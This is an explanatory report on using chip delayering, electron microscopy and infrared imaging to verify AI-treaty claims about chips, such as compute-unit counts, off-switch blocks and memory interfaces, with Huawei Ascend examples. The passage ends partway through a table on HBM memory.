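# Partial imaging and full circuit extraction in treaty inspections of AI chips

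## What inspectors would check on a chip, and what each layer shows

Destructive chip analysis means taking a finished chip apart and imaging its insides under a microscope to find out what its maker built. Companies do it to study a competitor's product, look for patent infringement or learn why a part failed. AI governance researchers have proposed using it in treaty inspections. States that agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems would want to know which AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run large models) the others make, how fast those chips are, and whether they have the security features the agreement requires. Inspectors could take a few chips from a factory or data centre and look inside. No AI treaty provides for such inspections. The proposals belong to arms-control theory, and the laboratory methods come mostly from commercial teardowns and failure analysis.

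An inspector has a die and a declaration. The die is the single piece of silicon that carries a circuit; a packaged chip may hold several. The declaration comes from the operator, the state, company or factory whose chips the inspectors examine. It may be a single line stating that the die has 144 compute units (repeated blocks that do arithmetic), or it may be a drawing of the entire circuit. The inspector must decide how much of the die to image. Imaging more layers takes more microscope time and shows foreign experts more of a design that the operator would rather keep secret, but any part left out could hold something the operator did not declare.

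### What the proposals ask for

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked how far the methods of nuclear inspection would carry over to AI chips. In Baker's hypothetical treaty, states must build certain features, including a unique identifier, into every cutting-edge AI chip. Inspectors try to establish that not many chips at declared sites lack these features. They use the identifiers to pick a random sample, at data centres and storage sites and also soon after production, and check that nobody has tampered with the chips. Random sampling suits this aim as long as non-compliant chips make up a sizeable share of the total. Baker found no obvious analogue in nuclear arms control for inspecting computer hardware, and said states would still have to develop affordable, privacy-preserving ways to check individual chips.

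Inspections could also start earlier, inside the chip factory, or fab. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production", to see whether they contain the agreed mechanisms. A half-made chip does not yet have its upper wiring, so its transistors lie near the surface and inspectors have less to remove. But inspecting the chip at this stage cannot show what is in the layers the factory adds afterwards.

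*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs for built-in ways around the rules, then check that a small number of randomly selected chips match the intended design. It suggests leaving this work to a few experts from each country, under strict information security. This is much more demanding than Baker's proposal. Confirming that a chip has the required security module would not show whether the rest of the chip matches its intended design.

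*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with monitoring of AI chips from fabrication onwards. It leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. According to its commentary, one difficulty is that the outside of a chip reveals little about its function. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, inspectors could weigh the vehicles that left a former missile plant and X-ray some of them. The drafters thought that current AI chips would still be recognisable by their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked next to the processor. Another article allows limits on a chip's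 arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision. If a maker builds such a limit into the hardware, an inspector could look for it on the die.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which include fab inspections. The purpose of inspections also varies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to ensure that a fab produces only authorised designs, while *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes random visits to production lines to look for unregistered AI-relevant chips. An inspector needs far less imaging to tell one known design from another than to verify the whole circuit.

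The fullest treatment of destructive analysis is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). They considered a case where a state trusts neither the factory nor the designer of a chip. For a random sample of chips, they proposed removing the layers, scanning them and verifying the circuit, and they marked all three steps as technically ambitious. Inspectors would check whether the manufactured layout precisely matches the claimed layout, and whether the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed circuit, with nothing added. They also proposed using scans to detect false performance figures. An inspector could estimate a chip's speed by comparing the chip with known devices, or could work out from the circuit how many operations it performs per clock cycle and measure the clock rate separately.

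Baker and colleagues also suggested that inspectors might save time by scanning only certain components, such as a known hardware security module, or only the memory that holds the first program a chip runs when it starts. They warned that the security module could be a decoy, present on the die but not functionally part of the chip, so inspectors must also examine how it connects to everything else.

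*Verification for International AI Governance*, the other large report of that year, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, relies on trusted hardware in a different way. It concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes needs narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have verified. If the parties do not trust each other's suppliers, someone has to look inside those devices too.

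Baker, Wasil and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart do not say how much of a die an inspector must image, and the draft agreement leaves the matter to its annex. Baker and colleagues name components that might suffice but give no figure for coverage. An Oxford study, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, says that inspectors should seek more assurance for more critical chips and should use several techniques, since no single one protects enough. Turning that principle into a number of layers or square millimetres requires knowing what each layer of a die can show.

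### From the bumps down to the transistors

An inspector would prefer to leave the chip whole, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains in its review of research on tampered chips that this is currently hard. X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, has so far needed the beam of a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging has limited resolution. It is more realistic to grind or etch the chip down and use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across an exposed surface and resolves details of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

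Delayering means removing a chip's layers one at a time so that a microscope can image each one. If the laboratory polishes away a layer before imaging it, that layer cannot be recovered from the same die. Each polished surface must also be extremely flat. The finest layers are only tens of nanometres thick and a large die is nearly 30 millimetres wide, so a tilt of about one part in a million is enough to expose two layers in the same image.

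Factories build a die from the transistors upwards, and the top is the side with the electrical connections. In most AI chips that side faces down into the package, so the laboratory has to free the die and turn it over before starting. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips came from versions of the 5-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and the "5 nanometres" is a marketing name that no single part of the chip has to match.) Dies of that generation have roughly these dimensions:

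| Level, from the top | Size of the smallest features | Instrument that resolves them |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps and pads | 20 to 100 micrometres | Light microscope or X-ray |
| Thick power and global wires | Half a micrometre to several micrometres | Light microscope |
| Intermediate wires | 40 to 400 nanometres | SEM |
| Finest wires, and the links between them | About 15 nanometres | SEM |
| Contacts and transistors | 5 to 20 nanometres | SEM for position, transmission electron microscope for shape |

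Bumps are the solder connections through which the die receives power and exchanges data, and pads are the patches of metal they sit on. Their pattern shows the size of the die and which edges face the memory, because each stack of HBM needs more than a thousand data connections packed closely together. It doesn't show what the circuit does with the data.

The thick wires underneath spread power across the die and carry the clock and other long-distance signals. Much of this level is a regular grid, and breaks in it often mark the edges of large functional areas. The grid also covers the layers below, so an inspector who stopped here would learn little about the logic.

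The next level contains the intermediate wires, which connect blocks (functional areas such as processor cores, caches and memory interfaces). An inspector who suspects that a security module is a decoy needs this level to see whether the module is connected to the rest of the chip and where the connections lead. It is harder to determine whether the rest of the chip depends on the module, and the wires alone are not enough to establish this.

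The finest wires belong to the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble digital logic. Examples are a NAND gate, which combines two signals into one, and a flip-flop, which stores a single bit. Vias, which are small vertical metal plugs, connect one level of wire to the next, and contacts connect the lowest wires to the transistors. An analyst can usually recognise a cell from the pattern of its contacts and lowest wires. One missing via can change what a circuit does, so an analyst must image the vias as well as the wires to recover the logic.

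The bottom layer contains the transistors, which are the chip's switches. An SEM image taken from above shows the position of each one. To see a transistor's shape, the laboratory cuts a TEM cross-section, a vertical slice of the chip less than a tenth of a micrometre thick. A transmission electron microscope then sends electrons through the slice and resolves details smaller than a nanometre. One slice can show the thickness of every layer at that spot, but not the circuit a micrometre to the side. Some properties don't show up in either instrument in routine use. Doping, the trace of other elements that decides which way a transistor switches, shows poorly in ordinary SEM images, so even a complete set of images may not show it clearly.

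An inspector can choose depth and resolution separately, going all the way down to the transistors and still taking only a coarse picture. Once the wires are off, a light microscope is enough to show the floorplan, the arrangement of large functional areas on the die. Memory forms even rectangles, logic looks mottled, and repeated compute units look alike. Newer processes change the order of the layers, as in Intel's 18A, which puts the power wires behind the transistors and the signal wires in front, so the laboratory has to plan which side to enter from.

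### Three levels of effort

The microscope time for one layer depends on its area and the pixel size. A die of 800 square millimetres is about the largest that a factory can print in one piece. An electron beam that records ten million pixels a second covers it in a little over two hours with 100-nanometre pixels, which are fine enough for the thick upper wires. The finest wires need pixels of about 5 nanometres. These are twenty times smaller in each direction, so the die needs 400 times as many, and the same beam takes 37 days of continuous imaging.

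Targeted analysis avoids most of this work by imaging only chosen regions, layers or cross-sections. The same beam can image a square 0.1 mm on each side in 40 seconds at the finest setting, far less time than the laboratory spends preparing the sample. This method suits cases where the inspector knows where to look. If a few regions are meant to represent the rest of the die, the inspector has to choose ones that the operator could not predict.

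In whole-layer comparison, inspectors image one layer across the full area of interest and compare it with the declared layout. This layout is a drawing of every shape on every layer, and the operator claims the chip was made from it. It is usually a GDSII file, a standard format for sending designs to a factory. A match shows that the layer agrees with the drawing, but not that the drawing is harmless. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the research organisation Flashbots, therefore treats finding a trustworthy "blueprint" as a separate step before chip analysis.

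Full extraction images every layer of the whole die and recovers the complete netlist, the list of all circuit elements and the connections between them. Software has to recognise each cell and follow each wire through each via. If ten layers needed the finest pixels, imaging with a single beam would take about a year. Only claims about everything on the die, such as the absence of hidden functions, require full extraction.

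Baker and colleagues proposed to shorten the wait by working in parallel. A laboratory could take as many copies of a chip as it has layers and stop at a different layer in each. It could also scan several samples of the same layer at once, since it needs several anyway to average out noise. Finally, it could use many beams together. Machines that write photographic masks for chip factories already do this, some with 260,000 beams. These methods would require more equipment and destroy more chips. Spreading the layers over many copies also assumes that the copies are identical, which the inspection is partly meant to check.

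Even with a finished netlist, the inspector still has to interpret the logic of billions of transistors. Engineers write a design in a hardware description language, a kind of source code for circuits, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against that code as an open research problem. The inspector could instead rerun the design software to generate a layout from the code, then compare that layout with the chip. But the software may produce a different layout each time, and Baker and colleagues quote an Amazon Web Services figure that a single modern design occupies between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores.

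## How the wording of a question decides how much must be imaged

Scher and Thiergart would require that manufactured AI chips "have the correct on-chip mechanisms". An inspector could take this to mean that the mechanism is somewhere on the die, that it matches an agreed drawing, or that it works correctly for every possible input. Once the sample is ready, checking that the mechanism is there takes minutes of microscope time. Checking how it behaves for every input could take a year of imaging with a single beam, plus time for analysis. If negotiators keep the wording vague, they leave undecided how much work an inspection requires.

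Engineers who check chips for tampering have the same difficulty. *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* (Kimura, Waite and colleagues, 2021) says a buyer wants to know whether a chip is authentic, whether it will work as intended for its whole life, and whether anyone has inserted something malicious. Ordinary factory tests check a chip's functions and operating limits, but the article concludes that these tests cannot cover everything that billions of transistors might do.

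It helps to phrase each question as a claim by the operator, so that a yes means the claim is true and a no means the inspector has found a violation. How much must be imaged depends on whether the claim is about one specific place on the die, at least one place anywhere on it, or every place. The evidence on imaging comes from commercial teardowns, failure analysis and research on tampered chips.

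### Claims that a small region can settle

If the operator claims that the die contains a certain security module, one good image of the module is enough to confirm it. *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, a 2019 overview, describes how an analyst who knows what to look for can pinpoint the relevant region and ignore the rest of the chip. Showing that the module is absent is harder, because a module missing from one spot could be somewhere else. A treaty can avoid the search by requiring the operator to declare the module's position, so that its absence from that spot is already a violation.

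A single differing shape disproves a claim that a region matches its declared layout, provided that the difference isn't dust or damage from polishing. To confirm the claim, the inspector has to compare every shape in the region, on every layer that the claim covers. Udelhoven, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Preparation, Imaging, and Design Extraction of the Front-End-of-Line and Middle-of-Line*, did this for a large region of a custom 14-nanometre chip. They delayered and imaged it, reconstructed the layout of the transistors and the connections just above them, and found a 100% match with the original file. Their result shows that a complete match is possible on fairly modern transistors, but it doesn't cover the rest of the die or the wiring higher up.

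Some properties, such as transistor spacing and layer thickness, are the same across the whole die because the factory puts the entire die through the same steps. One measurement can therefore confirm or rule out such a property. Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, report that the commercial laboratory Chipworks learns how a chip was made mainly from cross-sections, and that images taken from above add little. An inspector who relies on one cross-section must still compare memory with memory and logic with logic, because their transistors have different shapes. A package with several dies needs a cross-section of each, because different factories may have made them.

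### Claims about the whole die

To confirm that something is absent from a die, an inspector has to look everywhere it could be, whereas a single find is enough to show that it is present. Finding nothing in half the die does not rule it out in the other half. Imaging randomly chosen regions gives a probability of catching a violation but cannot prove that there is none. Even a complete search covers only the die that was imaged. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could tamper with a small part of a batch, so clearing a few dies does not clear the batch.

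Researchers often make the task easier by assuming that the original layout is harmless. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption. If only the factory or the shippers could have tampered with a chip, an analyst can show that nothing harmful was added by showing that the whole die matches the design files. The analyst must still image the same area, but does not have to work out what the circuit does. An inspector who also distrusts the designer cannot assume that the layout is harmless.

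A claim that a die has exactly 144 compute units sets both a minimum and a maximum. An inspector can confirm the minimum by finding 144 units anywhere on the die, but confirming the maximum also requires ruling out a 145th. Treaty limits on performance would mostly be maximums, so checking them requires an image of the whole die. That image can be coarse. *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (2017), which used block areas in a model of chip design, describes marking out the functional blocks as much easier than recovering the logic gates.

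By the same reasoning, large structures are an exception to the rule that absence is hard to prove. A large structure would appear even in a coarse image of the whole die, so such an image can show that it is absent. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed chips through their backs in infrared light, using modified digital cameras. At 1 to 2 micrometres per pixel, the images showed large blocks clearly enough to count, but not single gates. Huang estimated that the method could measure the size of a memory array to within a few rows or columns, even in a process below 10 nanometres, and concluded that it rules out medium-to-large changes to the circuit.

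A large added circuit can show up even in a coarse image because transistors take up space. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion transistors on a die of roughly 800 square millimetres, or about 100 per square micrometre. At that density, a million extra transistors would fill a square 100 micrometres on each side, which would be 100 pixels across in an image with one-micrometre pixels. An operator could hide them by scattering them among the ordinary logic. Huang noted that other tests might be needed to force an attacker to keep the added circuit in one place. A coarse image also can't show what a block does, so the operator has to account for every large area on the die.

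Huang also suggested a way to make small violations bigger. A designer can build in a self-test whose result depends on many bits the chip stores in normal operation. Anyone faking the right result must then add circuitry to track those bits. Huang calculated that on a 28-nanometre chip, a few bits would force an attacker to alter several square micrometres, enough to change how infrared light scatters from that spot. This works only on chips designed with such a test, and smaller processes need more bits.

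Claims about what a circuit does under all inputs are the most demanding to verify. Confirming one requires the complete circuit, but a single input that makes the chip break the rule is enough to refute it, and the inspector might find that input without a microscope. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) sets out the possible results of reverse engineering in stages, from a photograph of the die and a cross-section, through aligned images of each layer and then an unstructured netlist, to the identification of every function. The last stage requires a perfect reconstruction, on which analysts could run the same formal checks that engineers run on a new design.

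Even a perfect netlist may not be enough to verify a claim about a chip's behaviour. Torrance and James describe a chip with only 12,000 gates of digital logic. The laboratory annotated all of the logic twice and compared the results to catch mistakes. To simulate the chip, it also needed the contents of a protected memory, which it read by altering a connection on one chip with an ion beam. AI chips often have reprogrammable processors on the main die, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). New software could change the chip's behaviour after the inspection without changing the wiring, so a claim about behaviour has to cover the software too.

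### Resolution, area and the number of pixels

The smallest violation that matters sets the resolution, and the form of the question sets the area. The number of layers depends on where in the chip the violation could be. Together they give the imaging load:

pixels = number of layers × area ÷ (pixel size)²

An analyst needs about three pixels across the narrowest feature to see it reliably, which is why wires 15 nanometres wide call for 5-nanometre pixels. At that setting, one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die has 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels. A square 100 micrometres on each side has 4 × 10⁸, which is 80,000 times fewer. Pixel size has an equally large effect:

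| Pixel size | Pixels per layer, 800 mm² die | Pixels per layer, 100 µm square | Data per layer for the whole die, at one byte per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | 8 × 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 0.8 gigabytes |
| 100 nm | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 80 gigabytes |
| 20 nm | 2 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2 terabytes |
| 5 nm | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁸ | 32 terabytes |
| 1 nm | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 800 terabytes |

These figures multiply with the number of layers. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow*, Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) took apart a 45-nanometre circuit with 24 layers: 11 of metal, 10 of vias, two of polysilicon (the material of the transistors' gates) and one of active silicon. If an 800-square-millimetre die had the same 24 layers and each needed 5-nanometre pixels, the images would come to about 770 terabytes. But the upper wires are much thicker. If ten layers needed 5-nanometre pixels and the other 14 needed only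 50-nanometre pixels, those 14 would add little more than 1% to the data from the ten. An inspector can therefore estimate microscope time by counting the fine layers and almost ignoring the rest.

A single-beam microscope needs a month or more to image one fine layer, and multi-beam microscopes greatly shorten this. The manufacturer ZEISS says its 91-beam machine images a square centimetre in about three hours with 3.5-nanometre pixels, producing about 3 terabytes of data an hour. At that rate, a whole layer of an 800-square-millimetre die would take a day and produce around 70 terabytes. Nickell and Zeidler (2019), in *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, recorded 1.7 billion pixels of a delayered graphics processor in 0.6 seconds, at 5 nanometres per pixel. If the machine could sustain that rate, it would image a layer of the same 800-square-millimetre die in a little over three hours,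 plus the time added by moving the sample and overlapping the images.

These are the speeds of very expensive machines under good conditions. With an ordinary electron microscope, Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image less than one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. Preparing the sample is also difficult, although DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues have removed layers across entire 10-nanometre chips (*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

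Little published research covers the work that follows imaging. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Only four dealt with extracting circuits from chips with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors introduced at about 22 nanometres, and none dealt with the gate-all-around transistors that followed. The survey also found that perfect results require several samples of the same chip and that people still have to correct the software's output by hand. Laboratories that work for governments may be ahead of the published work. Still, an inspectorate could probably buy equipment fast enough to image a whole die before it could rely on getting an error-free netlist from the images.

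X-ray imaging leaves the layers in place, but for now it suits only small regions or thick wires. *LamNI* describes an instrument at a particle accelerator that imaged a square about 50 micrometres wide in a 16-nanometre chip, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. An 800-square-millimetre die contains more than 300,000 such squares. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument that needs no accelerator and resolves features of 160 nanometres, which is enough for some wires between blocks but not for the finest ones.

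Scanning in two passes can also save time. *EVHA* (2022), a proposed system for checking chips, reserves its second scan for targets of interest, because imaging a large area at high resolution can take prohibitively long. This approach depends on the violation leaving some trace in the first scan, as a misplaced memory array would. An inspector looking for a single swapped logic gate, which would leave no trace in that scan, still has to image the whole die at high resolution.

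### Ten claims and their cost

The table applies the rule to claims that an AI treaty might contain, assuming a 5-nanometre-generation chip. The pixel sizes are approximate. The start-up program in the fifth row is stored in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes in the chip's wiring. Torrance and James report that analysts can read this kind of memory directly from images, but that electrically programmed memory is harder to read.

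| Operator's claim | Form | Layers | Area | Pixel size | Level of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transistors are no more closely spaced than declared | Uniform property | All, in cross-section | One spot per die | Under 1 nm | Targeted analysis |
| The die has connections for no more than four memory stacks | Count | Bumps | Whole die | 5 µm | Targeted analysis |
| The die has no more than 144 compute units | Count | One | Whole die | 1 µm | Targeted analysis |
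| The die contains the declared off-switch block | Presence | The lowest few | One block | 5 nm | Targeted analysis |
| The start-up memory holds the declared program | Match | One or two | The memory | 5 nm | Targeted analysis |
| The security module matches its declared layout | Match | All | One block | 5 nm | Targeted analysis |
| There is no undeclared large block | Absence, large structure | One | Whole die | 1 µm | Targeted analysis |
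| No logic cell differs from the declared layout | Match | One | Whole die | 5 nm | Whole-layer comparison |
| No path bypasses the off-switch | Absence, small structure | All | Whole die | 5 nm in the fine layers | Full extraction |
| The chip refuses unlicensed work under all inputs | Behaviour | All, plus memory contents and software | Whole die | 5 nm in the fine layers | Full extraction, then formal checks |

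Three of the claims that targeted analysis can settle cover the whole die, but checking them takes relatively few pixels because a violation would be physically large. The claim about logic cells needs 40,000 times as many pixels as the limit on compute units, even though both cover the same area and require imaging only one layer.

### Rewording a claim about an off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip. Each block controls an essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. It starts with an allowance of zero, adds to it when it receives a valid licence, and subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the logic it controls. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so at the density of an H100 it would fit in a square about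 20 micrometres wide.

To check a claim of presence, such as "The chip contains the declared off-switch block," an inspector can image one small square of the die. At the finest setting, the square has 16 million pixels per layer, and a single beam records ten layers in 16 seconds. The inspector has to image an area two million times larger to check a claim of absence, such as "The chip has no off-switch bypass," and then trace every path through the logic, because a bypass could be one extra wire anywhere on the die. Treaty drafters could easily substitute one claim for the other, and a diplomat might not notice.

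Some wordings require an intermediate amount of imaging. Petrie proposes that auditors check on the chip's layout that several blocks guard every path for computing or moving data, and separately take apart a sample of manufactured chips to look for unauthorised changes. Software can do the first check without a microscope. The auditors then only have to confirm that the chips match the layout, so they can compare whole layers instead of extracting the full circuit. They must repeat this comparison on each layer where a bypass could run. This approach requires the operator to show the auditors the complete layout.

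Negotiators could also use the design's redundancy. According to Petrie, anyone who wants to use a chip without a licence has to disable most of its off-switch blocks. The smallest violation that matters is then thousands of small changes instead of one. If half the blocks were faulty, ten blocks picked at random would all look sound only about once in a thousand inspections. Checking that "most of the off-switch blocks work as declared" therefore takes far less imaging than checking that "no block has a bypass". An inspector could add a coarse image of the whole die to rule out a large set of compute units that have no off-switch blocks. This combination could miss a small change that defeats every block at once. The design is meant to prevent this by having each block treat everything outside it as untrusted, and the auditors would have to confirm on the layout that it does.

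## Counting compute units and measuring the memory interface

A limit on the number of compute units is one of the easiest claims to check, because the units are large and nearly identical. The picture that shows them also shows how many memory stacks the die can connect to. Commercial teardown firms and independent photographers already count both on AI chips, and their counts can be checked against chip makers' specifications. A picture shows only what the factory built, so to check a limit on performance, an inspector also has to learn how many of the units work and how fast they run.

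### Photographing the whole die

The laboratory can remove the die from its package, strip off its wiring and photograph what remains under a light microscope, which destroys the chip. Alternatively, it can photograph the chip through its back in infrared light, the method Huang tested. Silicon turns from opaque to transparent as the wavelength increases from 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. An ordinary camera sensor responds weakly in that range if its infrared-blocking filter is removed. Huang lit the chips with 1,070-nanometre LEDs. The light passed through the silicon, bounced off the lowest layers of metal and returned to the camera. The silicon and the sensor's weak response together reduce the signal about a hundredfold compared with visible light. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for the loss.

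One of the chips Huang photographed, a 55-nanometre processor 8 mm wide, was about 4,300 pixels across in the image. The main die of Huawei's Ascend 910, an AI chip from 2019, measures 14.6 by 31.25 mm. At the same scale, its image would have about 130 million pixels, so an inspector would probably have to stitch several photographs together. Each of its AI cores measures 1.9 by 3 mm, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Each core would cover about 1,000 by 1,600 pixels, and an inspector could still count the cores at a tenth of that resolution.

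Infrared imaging leaves the chip intact, so an inspector could photograph hundreds of chips from a data centre, give them back, and take apart only a few. This would help catch an operator who mixes a small number of non-compliant chips into a large stock.

The method needs bare silicon facing the camera, so the inspector first has to remove the cooler and any metal lid. Flip-chip packages, the usual kind for AI chips, suit it well because the die lies face down, with its back toward the camera. In the packages Huang examined, the back was already thin and mirror-polished. If the package stacks one logic die on top of another, the upper die hides the lower one.

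Newer manufacturing processes will make infrared imaging harder. Processes with backside power, such as Intel's 18A, put wires on both sides of the transistors, so infrared light hits metal whichever side it enters. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is also moving towards backside power. To get a reliable count, the laboratory would have to polish away one set of wires, which would destroy the chip.

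### Finding the repeated unit

Designers lay out a compute unit once and place copies of it across the die, mirroring or rotating some so that neighbours can share wiring. To count the copies, an analyst marks the outline of one unit, and software slides that outline across the picture in every orientation and scores the match at each position. The score peaks sharply at each copy. A die has at most a few hundred copies, so a person can check each one by eye.

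The pattern repeats at several scales, so the treaty has to define which one counts as a unit. NVIDIA (2022) describes the GH100, the die inside its H100 chip, as eight large clusters. Each cluster has nine pairs of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), for a total of 144 SMs, and each SM has four tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. The die therefore has 8, 72, 144 or 576 units, depending on the definition. The regular structure also helps inspectors catch counting mistakes. A count of 143 SMs would mean that one cluster differs from the other seven, and the inspector would check that cluster again.

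Units with the same name can differ greatly in size. Cutress (2019), in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, reported on a conference talk in which Huawei presented several versions of its Da Vinci AI core. The matrix circuit performs 512 multiply-adds per cycle in the Tiny version and 8,192 in the Max. A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI models consist largely of such steps. A treaty that allowed 32 "cores" without specifying their size would leave a sixteenfold range of performance.

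The inspector also has to image one unit closely. The multipliers inside it form another repeated pattern, which the analyst counts by rows and columns. An Ascend 910 core covers 5.7 square millimetres. A single electron beam images one layer of it in about a minute with 100-nanometre pixels, or in a little over six hours with 5-nanometre pixels. The coarse image of the whole die then shows whether the other units match the one imaged closely, though it would miss differences of a few gates.

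The close-up shows what a unit contains, but that is not always enough to tell how much work the unit does. STEEL Team and colleagues, who run a teardown laboratory for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared photographs of the dies of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and its predecessor. They found that the number of graphics units had increased from four to six, and the number of smaller AI cores from one to two. They could not identify any design change in the smallest general-purpose cores from the photographs alone, but benchmarks showed that those cores did 14% more integer work per clock cycle. A unit's size can also mislead. Partly because the newer chip was made with a denser process, each graphics unit had shrunk by about 28%, even though Huawei had added circuits for ray tracing.

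### Huawei's Ascend 910 and 910B

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes photographs of two generations of Huawei AI chips, published under the name Kurnalsalts. The performance and cache figures below come from CSET, which collected them from Huawei's technical documents. Performance is in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations per second, on 16-bit numbers.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
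|---|---|---|
| AI cores on the die | 32 | 25 |
| Size of the compute die | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Area of the compute die | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| Cache shared by all cores | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| Rated speed of the fastest model | 320 TFLOPS | 400 TFLOPS |

The count for the Ascend 910 agrees with what Huawei said at the 2019 conference. TechInsights, a commercial teardown company, also lists 32 cores and an area of 456 square millimetres.

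Huawei disclosed much less about the 910B, so the photograph adds more. CSET had only documents, including those for more than 20 server products. The documents listed 20 to 25 active cores, depending on the model. CSET suggested that either the die still had 32 cores, many of them unusable because of manufacturing defects, or Huawei had designed a die with fewer cores. The photograph appears to show 25, which supports the explanation that Huawei designed a smaller number. This count also fits the documents, because an early version of the top model had 25 active cores, the maximum for such a die.

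The type of core is less certain than the number of cores. Kurnalsalts believes they are a newer type than those in the 910, but this is an inference. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC was thought to have made the 910B die, but settling that takes other evidence.

The 910B has 22% fewer cores than the 910, but its fastest model is rated 25% faster. An inspector who ranked the two chips by core count would get the order wrong. CSET attributes half of the increase to a higher clock speed, which no photograph can show. Another quarter comes from adding a second vector unit, a circuit for simpler arithmetic, to each core, which a close image could reveal. The last quarter comes from Huawei beginning to include the vector units in its rating.

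Area alone doesn't explain the difference either. The 910B die is 46% larger, although the seven missing cores would have taken up only about 40 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason was a process that packs transistors less densely. The larger cache must also account for some of the growth. At the density of a good 7-nanometre process, the memory cells for an extra 160 MB need at least 36 square millimetres, and the circuits around them take up additional area. An inspector could measure the cache on the photograph and see how much of the growth remains unexplained.

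Kurnalsalts also published a photograph of the Ascend 610, a chip that, according to Tom's Hardware, does not officially exist. Its die has 16 general-purpose processor cores, eight large AI cores and some smaller ones. An inspector has to count each type of core on such a die separately. The example also matters for a treaty because someone outside the company could identify the main contents of an unannounced chip from one photograph.

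### Counting what is in the package

Tom's Hardware lists an input/output die, four HBM stacks, and two dummy dies in the Ascend 910 package, in addition to the compute die. The dummy dies are blank pieces of silicon that make the package uniform. Someone who looked at the package from above and counted every rectangle beside the compute die as memory would count too many stacks. A cross-section distinguishes a memory stack from a dummy die by showing the stack's several thin dies and the vertical connections between them.

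Total silicon area is a poor guide for the same reason. Cutress reported 1,228 square millimetres for the whole package, and the compute die makes up only 37% of that.

Some packages contain more than one compute die. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight memory stacks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Notebookcheck reported from a teardown that the Ascend 910C also has two compute dies. CSET found that the documents for the fastest 910C originally listed 50 cores, which matches two dies of 25, and that later versions listed only 24. An inspector who checked only one of two dies would miss half the compute units. A treaty could therefore set its limit per package and require inspectors to examine every die in it.

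The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, warned in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a customer could order a die just below a warning threshold and have another company package it into a product that exceeds the performance limit. A die that inspectors have cleared at the factory could likewise end up in a more powerful package, so inspectors have to do a count on finished chips as well as at the factory.

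### Reading the memory interface from the edge of the die

Large AI models spend much of their time moving data between memory and the compute units, so a treaty may limit memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Bandwidth depends on the number of data wires and the speed of each:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = number of data wires × gigabits per second on each wire ÷ 8

An image gives the first factor. Each HBM stack connects to an interface block on the edge of the compute die. These blocks are long rectangles with a dense field of tiny bumps above them, and they line up with the places where the stacks sit. Inside each block, a smaller pattern repeats once for every channel, a group of wires that works independently of the others. The analyst counts the blocks and multiplies by the width that the memory standard prescribes:

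| Memory generation | Data wires per stack | Channels per stack | Typical top speed per wire | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 8 | 2.4 Gb/s | 307 GB/s |
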